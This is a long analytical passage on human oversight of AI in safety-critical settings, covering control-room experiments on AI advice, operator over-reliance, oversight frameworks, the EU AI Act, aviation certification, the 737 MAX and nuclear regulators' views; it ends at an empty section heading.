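Two papers from 2025 analyse the experiment further. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 people without the AI and 21 with it, allowing for each person's readings before the critical alarms. Pupils were significantly smaller in the AI group (p = 0.003), by 5 to 9 per cent depending on the fault. Pulse was also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.148), and neither skin temperature nor conductance differed significantly.

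The smaller pupils in the AI group seem to be weaker evidence of a lighter mental load than the paper claims. The analysis appears to treat several readings from one person as if they came from different people, which usually makes a result look more certain than it is. Even if the AI group was thinking less hard, that is as consistent with its lower awareness scores as with relief from unnecessary effort.

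*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports on the larger experiment, with 92 participants in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and no system for prioritising alarms. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had the AI as well. The last two groups seem to contain largely the same people as the 2024 paper, since the group sizes match and the test results nearly do. The papers' agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

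The AI group was again faster in the two easier faults, and in the second its outcomes were also less serious. But its error rate did not differ significantly from the third group's in any of the three faults. Almost everyone succeeded in the first, which left little room for improvement. The only significant fall in errors from one group to the next came from prioritising alarms in the cooling fault, where alarms flooded the screen.

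Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models. For the cooling fault, the models disagree about the AI.

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, alarms not prioritised | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| The same, plus AI | 0.31 | 0.45 |

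The first model is probably the better guide. The second seems to treat the group as a single number from 1 to 4, which implies that each addition helps, or hurts, by a similar amount. Such a model can't easily show that paper procedures worked better than what came after them. But with about 21 people in each group, the gap between 0.52 and 0.31 is only four or five people.

Another reason for doubt about the cooling fault is that a shorter response time may be worse. In the 2024 paper, the average response time for this fault fell from 788 seconds to 680 with the AI. Amazu and colleagues define response time differently for this fault, as how long the operator kept the reactor under control, so a longer time is better. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, the AI group lost control sooner on average. The difference was not significant in either paper.

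The 2025 study was designed mainly to predict which participants would fail, using records that a plant already keeps, such as alarms and mouse clicks. The Bayesian network was right in 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 72 per cent for always predicting success, but it missed more than a fifth of the failures. Its best predictor, the number of alarms, is partly circular, because a participant failed the cooling task by triggering the reactor's highest temperature alarm, and a control room would need the warning before that alarm.

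Reaction time, the measure on which the AI looks best, did not help predict errors. Neither did the SPAM scores when the researchers added them to the second model. Self-rated awareness was a strong predictor, but people gave those ratings after the task, when they could already tell whether it had gone well. The AI group's lower SPAM scores may have been harmless, but nobody in this experiment had to step in because the AI was endangering the plant, which is when an operator would need awareness most.

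Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe two older studies of decision support systems for nuclear plants. The systems shortened response times and reduced workload in tests, one of which used graduate students as operators. These studies also did not measure awareness.

### When the advice is wrong

The clearest recent test of wrong AI advice comes from nursing. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and judged who would need urgent care. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100 per cent. These percentages depend on how the researchers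 scored decisions, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its exact size. Participants were misled even though the screen also showed data that did not support the wrong prediction.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test on general questions. Participants saw an AI model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing these answers made people considerably more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. If there is time, a control room could similarly ask operators for their own reading of the pressure trend before showing them the AI's diagnosis.

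Over-reliance also seems to grow with use. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises experiments in which people relied more on AI recommendations the more they used them, even in short sessions spread over a longer period. They relied on the AI fairly sensibly in easy decisions but much too heavily in difficult ones. If operators behave the same way, a one-day experiment will make AI support look safer than it is.

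Whether the harm from wrong advice outweighs the benefit of right advice depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose operators correctly handle 80 of 100 faults on their own, 95 with right advice and 45 with wrong advice. The advice then helps if it is right more than 70 per cent of the time, because 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80. An AI tool that is right in 90 per cent of familiar faults would raise the number handled correctly from 80 to 90. If it is right in only half of unfamiliar faults, it would lower the number for those faults to 70. These figures are invented, but they show how a tool could improve a plant's average performance and still make a serious accident more likely.

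### What happens with licensed operators

Most of the evidence comes from students, who are cheap and easy to recruit. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, point out that an influential pooled analysis of automation experiments included 18 studies, only four of which used anyone other than students. That analysis supports the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder: the more a machine does, the better people perform when it works and the worse they perform when it fails.

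Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea with licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, and concluded that it did not hold for such complex work. Other researchers objected that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect the effect. They also noted that the crews' own ratings supported the idea. It still seems unknown how far training protects a crew when automation fails.

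Results from beginners sometimes carry over to experienced operators. Researchers at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, followed up earlier simulator studies by testing formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator, and the results further validated the earlier findings. The Halden display of success paths also helped real reactor operators, but it wasn't designed to give them bad advice.

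Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a European trial with eight licensed air traffic controllers, each with more than ten years' experience. Over three days, they separated traffic sometimes with a tool that only detects conflicts between aircraft and sometimes with AI advice on how to resolve them. The AI had learned from real controllers' decisions, so its advice should feel familiar, which may encourage controllers to accept it whether or not it is right. A trial this small can reliably detect only large effects.

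Researchers studying language models have mostly tested the software rather than the operator who uses it. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exam that American reactor operators take. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), experts judge AI agents against a curriculum for trainee controllers. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) come closer to control-room use in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, with an agent designed to help operators in a reactor simulator. A model that passes the licensing exam probably gives better advice than one that fails it, but the exam doesn't test whether a crew would notice the model's mistakes.

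### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

Even a very accurate AI tool can be wrong most of the times it speaks up, if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a dangerous event develops in 1 of every 1,000 shifts. The AI detects 95 per cent of these events and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal shifts. In 100,000 shifts:

- 100 shifts have a real event, and the AI detects 95 of them.
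- 99,900 shifts are normal, and the AI raises a false alarm in 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real. An operator who works 200 shifts a year would get about two alarms a year and see a real one roughly every five years. After ten false alarms in a row, many people would stop hurrying to respond.

Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake, because the alarm raises the chance of a real event from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If a second, independent detector with the same accuracy and its own sensor also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. But if both detectors read the same stuck gauge, the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

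Designers can also try to improve the AI itself, and the table shows which improvements matter.

| Events detected | False alarms in normal shifts | Alarms that are real | Events missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9% | 5 |
| 100% | 1% | 9% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 49% | 5 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 44% | 20 |

Cutting false alarms greatly increases the operator's trust in an alarm, while perfect detection barely changes it. The last row shows the likely drawback of cutting them. Software that suppresses doubtful alarms will usually suppress some real ones, and the operator never sees those. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a hypothetical nuclear plant that has cut its staff because it has an AI filter, which then labels a slow fall in coolant pressure as harmless. Designers still have good reason to want such filters, because prioritising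 alarms was the most useful change in the formaldehyde experiment. Moving doubtful alarms down the list would be safer than hiding them.

### The trial that would settle it

A convincing trial would take experienced crews and give half of them the AI for six months or more. The other half would need prioritised alarms and good procedures, because doing better than crews in a badly designed control room proves little. Both groups would face rare faults in a simulator at the start, middle and end of the trial. In some of these simulations, but never in a working plant, researchers would make the AI give wrong advice. The crews would know that this could happen but not when.

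In experiments that give operators wrong advice, the advice has to be believable. Skraaning (2024), which describes a new laboratory at Halden for studying failed automation, lists several forms that such failures take. Automation can continue towards its goal without detecting that part of the process has failed, hide the failure from the operator, or work against another automatic system. Researchers at Halden have already planted related faults. A presentation published by the NRC describes an experiment with computerised procedures that tested whether participants would detect a failure in the system's automatic checks.

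The trial's main result should be how often the plant leaves its safe limits, reported separately for right and wrong advice, because an average over all faults could hide the harm that sceptics expect. Speed should count only where a slower response would have come too late. Whatever oversight the law requires of operators, the trial would show how often crews overrule the AI when it is wrong and when it is right.

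The main obstacle to a trial is finding enough crews. If 20 per cent of crews mishandle a fault without AI, and 40 per cent do when an AI gives them wrong advice, a trial with one such fault per crew would need about 80 crews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports that one licensed crew took part in studies in the Halden simulator in 2022 and seven in 2023. At seven a year, testing 160 crews would take about 23 years. Giving each crew several faults would help less than it seems, because a crew that has just noticed the AI make a mistake will be more wary of its advice. A more realistic plan is to run the trial at many plants at once, in the simulators where crews already train.

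Field data could supplement the trial but not replace it. Ship Management International's *Joint Orca AI-NorthStandard study highlights strong impact of AI on navigational safety* describes a year of AI use on ships' bridges, over more than 10.8 million nautical miles, which is longer use than the laboratory studies cover. Dangerous close encounters were less common in months 10 to 12 than in the first three months after installation. But the ships already had the AI in the first three months, so the comparison can't separate its effect from crews settling in or from a change of season. A marine insurer and the company that sells the system carried out the study.

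Researchers should switch the AI off without warning in the last session of a control-room trial. If the crews that had used the AI for six months then did worse than the crews that never had it, the plant would have to treat an AI outage as a hazard and keep its operators in practice at working without the AI.

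## Whether people can oversee automated safety functions

Unlike an AI tool that only gives advice, an automated safety function such as an emergency shutdown acts without waiting for an operator. The operator's job is to watch it and step in if it goes wrong. Laws and company plans rely heavily on this kind of oversight, and Havtil has found many Norwegian companies counting on a person to catch an AI's failures. But research on how people work with machines suggests that people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. The dispute is mainly about how much safety a company can claim for having a person in the control room, and less about whether to keep one there.

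### The case for a person

People often have information that the software lacks. If welders start work beside the fuel terminal's tank, the operator can allow for this even though no sensor detects it. In Havtil's *AI on human terms*, Jan Tore Ludvigsen, who heads human factors at Equinor, argues that AI is better at finding patterns in large amounts of data and people are better at putting information into context. Markussen and colleagues judged in 2024 that AI could not handle new and complex situations well enough by itself, and expected human oversight to remain essential for the foreseeable future. AI has improved a great deal since then, but even a better model can't allow for the welders unless someone enters that information.

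A person can also be held accountable for a decision. An operator who continues a delivery despite a warning can explain why to an investigator, and may lose their job over it. And a person with a hard-wired stop button can halt the flow even if the software fails in a way nobody foresaw.

### Why people miss failures

Markussen and colleagues review research on people whom automation has taken "out of the loop". These people tend to assume that everything is fine and the system is right, and they become less alert. When the automation fails, they suddenly have to work out what is happening while regaining control. Designers can make this worse by automating whatever they can and leaving the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks.

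Reliable automation gives people little practice at catching its failures. If a shutdown function fails dangerously once every ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will see such a failure about once in fifty years, so most operators will retire without seeing one. Markussen and colleagues conclude that as a system becomes more capable and reliable, the operator becomes less likely to take over in a critical situation, and failing to take over has worse consequences.

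Much of this research concerns conventional automation. AI may be harder to oversee, because updates can change how it behaves and a language model can make a bad plan sound convincing. Even in the formaldehyde-plant experiment, where nobody had to stop the AI, people who had its advice knew less about what the plant was doing than people without it.

Ludvigsen gives the example of drivers in eastern Norway who follow their satnav onto ski trails that serve as roads in summer. Some can see they are on a ski trail but keep driving until the car gets stuck. The example illustrates over-trust but does not measure it, and control-room operators have far more training than motorists. Ludvigsen supports legal requirements for human control but objects when technology companies say their products are suitable for safety-critical work as long as a person monitors them. That shifts responsibility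 to the end user, who may be blamed for failing at a task few people could do well.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument by Sarah Sterz and others that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. For each condition, the table adds a check that an assessor could make at the terminal.

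| Condition | What it means | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | The overseer has the means to reduce the risk. | Freeze the AI's computer during a test and ask the operator to stop the flow. See whether the valve closes. |
| Access to the relevant facts | The overseer knows enough to recognise the danger and deal with it. | Give the AI a false level reading in a simulator. See whether the operator can find a reading that contradicts it. |
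| Self-control | The overseer is in charge of their own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for example. | Compare overtime records with drill results, and hold some drills near the end of a night shift. |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to do the job properly. | Find out whether operators lose a production bonus if they stop a delivery. |

All four have to hold, so strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. A well-rested, conscientious operator with a perfect view of the process still can't oversee it effectively if the stop button doesn't work.

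Motivation is probably the easiest condition to overlook. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading is very different from running a fuel terminal, but a company that tells an operator to check everything may get the same result.

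The conditions are harder to apply to attention, which varies during a shift. An operator may meet all four at 9 a.m. but only three at 4 a.m. the next morning, so an assessor also needs to know how often the operator meets all four.

### The 2026 framework and air traffic control

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They treat it as the work of an organisation rather than one person, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company therefore can't show that oversight works just by appointing an overseer.

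The framework divides oversight into layers that work at different speeds. One of its examples is air traffic control, where AI can forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict collisions and recommend new flight paths.

| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Collision alerts, predicted flight paths, radar | Reject or change the AI's advice, or switch off a function |
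| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers | Logs, error patterns, incident reports | Retrain the model or redesign the system |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audit results, incident reports, evidence that the organisation follows the rules | Demand evidence, order corrections or suspend a system |

Suppose the AI recommends a turn that avoids one aircraft but puts the flight in the path of another. The controller sees the second aircraft on the radar, chooses a different turn and reports the error. An engineer replays the incident and finds that the AI used an old wind estimate. The developers fix the fault, and a compliance officer checks that they tested the new version before controllers used it.

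People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible. Knowing which requirement isn't met helps an assessor choose the right remedy. If the only level gauge is stuck, training operators to interpret it better won't help, but adding a second gauge might.

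Some of the paper's own authors filled in the air traffic example, so it describes how oversight should work and doesn't measure how well it works. They also say that oversight is almost never infeasible in air traffic control. This may be because controllers direct aircraft all day and compare the AI's predictions with what they see. An operator who watches a shutdown function for years without needing it gets no such practice. Even for controllers, the example lists heavy workload and an unclear division of duties with supervisors as ways oversight could fail.

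For automated safety functions, the slower layers of oversight may be more useful than the faster ones. Nobody can check a split-second decision to close a valve as it happens, but an engineer can review the next morning whether it was right. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems in which several AI models interact. They also warn that, over time, people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

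### The drone study

Designers could make the overseer's job easier by blocking options the software classifies as dangerous. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how blocking options affects people's sense of responsibility.

The researchers recruited 274 participants online and did not require experience with drones. Participants watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, a sound signalled that they should take over. Ten seconds later they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always selectable in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated statements such as "I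 was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

| Comparison | Felt responsibility | Correct decisions in the first nine videos |
|---|---|---|
| One action against two, four or six | Significantly lower with one | Significantly more with one |
| Two, four and six actions against each other | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The overall effect on felt responsibility was statistically significant (p < 0.001). As expected, people did well when the only action they could choose was the right one. More surprisingly, cutting the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve their decisions. The AI blocked the least suitable actions first, so the remaining wrong action may have been the one people were most likely to choose anyway.

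The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI's developer. The paper's summary reports the same for the AI itself, but its detailed results show a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

Faas, Uth and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as people keep a meaningful choice. However, no participant could have prevented the final crash in their study, and those with two or more actions available still felt more responsible for it. Felt responsibility therefore seems to depend on whether people appear to have a choice, which makes it a poor guide to whether they have control. A company could give operators two buttons that have no effect, and the operators could still accept blame for the outcome. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices", which an assessor can detect by testing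 whether the buttons change what happens.

The study also says little about vigilance, because a sound announced every problem and each video was over in less than a minute.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output, although this awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it.

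*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that human oversight addresses risks that persist after a company has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and risk management. A company therefore can't use an overseer to excuse a system that fails those requirements.

The Act's category for critical infrastructure covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in a gas network or a power station could fall under it. The category doesn't list chemical works or air traffic control, but AI there may count as high-risk on other grounds, for example as a safety component of certain machinery that needs outside assessment.

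According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat AI as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Control software for a gas network could therefore qualify even if nobody calls it a safety system. Markussen and colleagues read the Act as also covering AI that could interrupt gas deliveries. They consider it unclear whether advisory, planning and condition-monitoring tools are covered, because the Act exempts some systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks.

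None of this applies yet. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, so companies know they will need effective oversight but have no agreed European standard for showing they have it.

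Using a required stop button can create a hazard. Stopping everything would set adrift a drilling rig that is held in place by thrusters, and stopping an AI that detects gas leaks would leave the plant without that protection. The assessor has to check whether the button stops the software and whether the rig or plant will be safe afterwards.

### Advice, shutdowns and bypasses

The word "oversight" covers different jobs, depending on what happens if the person does nothing. The table compares three systems the terminal could have.

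| System | If the operator does nothing | The person's main job | A likely human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that advises when to divert the flow | Petrol keeps flowing | Decide whether to follow the advice | Following bad advice |
| AI that recognises an overflow on camera and closes the valve | The valve closes if the AI recognises the overflow | Close the valve by hand if the AI misses it | Waiting for the AI to act |
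| A high-level switch that closes the valve, which people may only bypass | The valve closes if the switch works | Test the switch and control any bypass | Leaving the bypass on after a test |

Markussen and colleagues think that AI could eventually be added to safety functions where only a person can trigger a shutdown today. The person could still trigger the shutdown, but whether adding AI is purely a gain depends on how closely they keep watching.

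Suppose an operator working alone catches 90 per cent of overflows and the AI catches 95 per cent. If the operator also catches 90 per cent of those that the AI misses, together they catch 99.5 per cent. If the operator comes to trust the AI and catches only 20 per cent of its misses, the total falls to 96 per cent, which is still better than the operator alone. But if the AI catches only 80 per cent in real emergencies, and the operator still catches only 20 per cent of its misses, the total is 84 per cent, and the terminal would have been safer without the AI. These figures are invented, but a company could measure the real ones.

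The conventional switch closes the valve without anyone having to watch for an overflow. People can still bypass the switch, for example to test it without interrupting a delivery. An assessor can check who approved each bypass, how long it lasted and what protected the tank in the meantime, all of which are much easier to establish than whether an operator was paying attention.

### Worked example: a 200-second warning

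Even an attentive operator needs enough time to respond. Suppose a warning comes 200 seconds before it is too late for a shutdown to help, about as much notice as the AI gave in the hydrogen case. The other figures here are illustrative.

| Step | Time needed | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices the warning | 30 seconds | 170 seconds |
| The operator diagnoses the problem | 90 seconds | 80 seconds |
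| The operator acts | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |

The operator finishes with 20 seconds to spare. A 30-second delay from a phone call would make the operator 10 seconds late, even if they did everything right.

An average time also does not show how often the operator will be too slow. Suppose the times for the three steps vary independently, with standard deviations of 10, 30 and 15 seconds. The standard deviation of the total is then √(10² + 30² + 15²) = 35 seconds. If the total follows a bell curve around its average of 180 seconds, the operator will be too late about 28 per cent of the time. The 30-second delay raises this to about 61 per cent.

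Removing the 30 seconds it takes to notice the warning would cut late responses to about 7 per cent. A louder alarm might achieve some of that reduction. But if the AI fails without raising an alarm, noticing could take far longer than 30 seconds, and the time taken by the rest of the response would hardly matter.

### Automatic detection and its costs

Because people are slow to notice such failures, Markussen and colleagues urge the industry to explore automatic ways of detecting unsafe conditions caused by AI. Like the terminal's high-level switch, such a detector must not depend on the AI's software. It might measure pressure or temperature and shut the process down at a fixed limit.

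Detectors and operators can both fail unnoticed. Staff can find a faulty detector with a scheduled test, but testing an operator cannot guarantee that the operator will be alert on a later shift.

The drawbacks are considerable, though Markussen and colleagues don't quantify them. The company has to pay for new sensors and for software that meets the strict safety standards. A sensitive detector also causes needless shutdowns, and staff who tire of them may be tempted to bypass it.

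Engineers can reduce needless shutdowns by installing three sensors and shutting the plant down only when at least two detect danger, so one faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown by itself. If each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of dangerous events, at least two will miss the same event only about 3 times in 10,000. But the company then has to buy, test and repair three sensors, and the calculation fails if the same dirt or software fault affects them all.

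A few measurements can miss some dangers, such as a crane moving towards a person while its load, speed and position are all within their limits. In such cases the company may have to keep people out of the area or leave the AI out of the control system. Ludvigsen favours keeping machine learning out of Equinor's control systems until the company can document that the technology is reliable and that people can retain control.

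### Drills that would settle the question

The best test would be to run unannounced drills in a simulator and record how often operators bring the plant to a safe state in time. Faults should come after hours of routine work, and many sessions should have none, because operators who expect a fault will look for it. In some drills, the AI should fail without an alarm. Assessors should also count unnecessary interventions, since an operator who shuts everything down at the first doubt would otherwise get a perfect score.

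Equinor dropped an AI assistant for the control room after simulator tests with its operators showed that the assistant's decisions were not reliable enough. An oversight drill would show whether operators catch unreliable decisions in time.

The number of drills a company needs depends on how much protection it wants to claim. Safety standards recommend against assuming that operators fail less than one time in ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its operators fail no more often than that, a company would need 29 comparable drills without a failure, or 46 with one failure. Five crews doing two drills each a year could complete 29 in about three years.

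Showing that operators fail no more than once in 100 times would take about 300 drills without a failure, or thirty years at ten drills a year. If operators passed the easier test of failing no more than once in 10 times, a company could reasonably count them as one barrier among several. If they failed a third of the drills, the company would have to stop claiming a tenfold reduction in risk and find a protection that works when nobody notices the problem.

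## Whether evidence from other industries applies to AI

Drills in one control room can take years to produce enough evidence, so companies also look to industries with longer records. Aviation, nuclear power and the makers of safety equipment have decades of data, but very little of it concerns AI. Supporters of using this data say that companies would otherwise have to learn from their own accidents. Sceptics answer that the data describes machines that did not change after testing, as AI systems can.

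Three questions help decide whether evidence applies. Does the failure happen the same way in both settings? Is the outcome that researchers measured the one that matters in the new setting? Will the system stay as it was when they tested it? The table applies these questions to two claims that the fuel terminal might borrow from aviation for its AI forecasting tool.

| Question | "People are slow to notice when automation fails" | "Certified flight software very rarely fails" |
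|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism? | Largely. Pilots and operators both watch systems that nearly always work. | No. Engineers wrote the flight software's rules, but the tool learned from data. |
| Same outcome? | Partly. Pilots may have seconds to respond, and operators minutes. | No. Failures per flight hour are not wrong forecasts per delivery. |
| Unchanged after testing? | Mostly. People change slowly, though their training differs. | No. The supplier may retrain the tool every month. |

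The terminal could use the claim about people with some adjustment, but not the claim about software.

AI developers often report accuracy, while safety engineers want to know how likely a system is to fail when it is needed, and this difference is easy to miss. A camera system that correctly classifies 9,990 of 10,000 images is 99.9 per cent accurate. It could still miss every overflow if only ten of the images show one and those are the ten it gets wrong.

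### Why aviation has been cautious

For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI, who had worked for 31 years on average. According to the paper, the aviation industry keeps AI out of safety-critical systems in Europe and the United States and doesn't let any system learn during a flight. An aircraft can collect data as it flies, but the manufacturer can use those data to change the software only by developing and certifying a new version.

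The main difficulty is that certification depends on the product staying the same. A manufacturer may spend five years researching and testing a component, and then won't change it unless something goes badly wrong. One specialist contrasted this with machine learning, where a certified system may be different five years later. Another pointed out that each round of training could create hazards that nobody had considered in earlier versions.

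The specialists also worried that the data used to train AI contains few emergencies. After an accident, investigators may be unable to work out what to change in the training to prevent another.

They disagreed about the remedy. Most thought some form of certification would still be possible, for example by specifying how well an AI component must perform or by limiting its outputs. One doubted that it made sense to certify a system in advance if it was designed to change. That objection applies most strongly to a model that keeps learning in service. If the supplier freezes the model, a regulator can assess that version, but has to assess the model again after retraining.

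How much of aviation's approach is worth copying depends on why it worked. Hayes and Skogstad cite John Downer for the view that aviation became reliable through a huge number of flight hours and designs that hardly change. The more common explanation is certification, compliance and backup systems. If Downer is right, an AI company that copies aviation's certification but updates its product every month leaves out the main source of aviation's reliability.

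Work within aviation also varies. Air traffic control, which one specialist called "barely controlled chaos", relies more on judgement and risk assessment than aircraft manufacturing does. Evidence from controllers may therefore suit a busy control room better than evidence from aircraft design. The boundary around safety-critical systems is also less firm in practice. One specialist said that pilots use attractive but uncertified tools as their main source of information, despite instructions not to. An operator could similarly rely on a forecasting tool that the terminal bought only for planning.

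Ten interviews can identify concerns but can't show how common or serious they are. At least one concern has outside support. The specialists described AI developers from other fields who did not realise how much rare cases matter in aviation, and Norway's regulator found a similar gap in knowledge offshore.

### What European aviation rules now allow

In Europe, the restriction is looser than the interviews suggest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stated in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying guidance on safety-related AI to certification projects. It did so through special conditions, which are requirements for features that the ordinary rules don't cover. The guidance concerned AI that supports people such as pilots and controllers.

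EASA is still preparing general rules. In November 2025, it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations where the human user may not be present.

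One European principle could be useful well outside aviation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The terminal's forecasting tool would need qualification, because the forecast and the screen the operator compares it with rely on the same readings.

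### Lessons from the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

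Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and use a procedure they already knew. It had tested in a simulator how pilots responded to an unwanted nose-down command. But it had not simulated the false sensor reading that caused the command and also set off several warnings. Many pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

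MCAS was not AI, but software that followed fixed rules. It responded to a false sensor reading as its specification required, so the 737 MAX crashes are not evidence of how often a trained model goes wrong. Some of the evidence they provide about the decisions people make around automation does apply to AI.

| What went wrong | Does it carry over to AI? | What to check at the terminal |
|---|---|---|
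| The software acted on one sensor | Yes. Better training can't correct a false reading that nothing else contradicts. | Whether the AI tool has a second, separate level gauge |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly | Yes. A company can make the same assumption about its operators. | How long operators take in a simulator with all the related alarms sounding |
| Boeing gave the software more power during development without fully updating its safety assessment | Yes. Retraining or a wider role can change an AI tool as much. | Whether each change leads to a new assessment |
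| The software could move the tail surface far enough to overpower the pilots' controls | Only if the AI can act on equipment with similar force | Whether an operator can always close the valve by hand |

Hayes and Skogstad draw the third lesson, that a company can underestimate the size of a change and fail to review it properly. The later review of Boeing's safety culture is relevant to why staff might not object to such a change, but it examined the company rather than this software.

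### The nuclear regulators

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned the consultancy Adelard to assess whether nuclear sites could justify using AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is advice to the regulator, not the regulator's policy. It concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software, and that the obstacles are effectively insurmountable except in the simplest uses.

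Testers can't infer much about an AI model from the cases they have tried. With conventional software, they can test the values at the edges of a range and predict what happens in between, because they understand the program's logic. But an AI model may fail on an input that lies between two it handled correctly. Testers also often lack a complete specification to test against, since engineers who could write one would probably use ordinary software instead.

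British nuclear assessors normally expect a software developer to show excellent practice at every stage and an independent team to examine the finished product. Both kinds of evidence are harder to provide for AI, because good practice is still changing quickly and an independent team can often examine a trained model only by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs.

Adelard leaves room for plants to use AI. A plant could show that it can tolerate anything the AI does, that other equipment or people prevent the harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. For example, a physical stop could keep an AI-controlled valve from opening beyond a safe flow rate. A random number generator connected to the same valve would be just as safe, so the plant would still have to explain why it wanted the AI. Limiting the AI this way does well on the third question because the stop stays the same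 however often the supplier retrains the model.

The US documents that Adelard cites are more general. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a strategic plan for AI in 2023, and in 2024 it published a paper with the British and Canadian regulators on developing AI for nuclear uses. The three regulators warned that people who trust an AI completely may stop being an effective backup, and suggested traditional software as one possible safeguard. Neither document sets a reliability figure for AI to meet. American plants have mostly avoided the problem so far by using AI for documents.

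### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 permits

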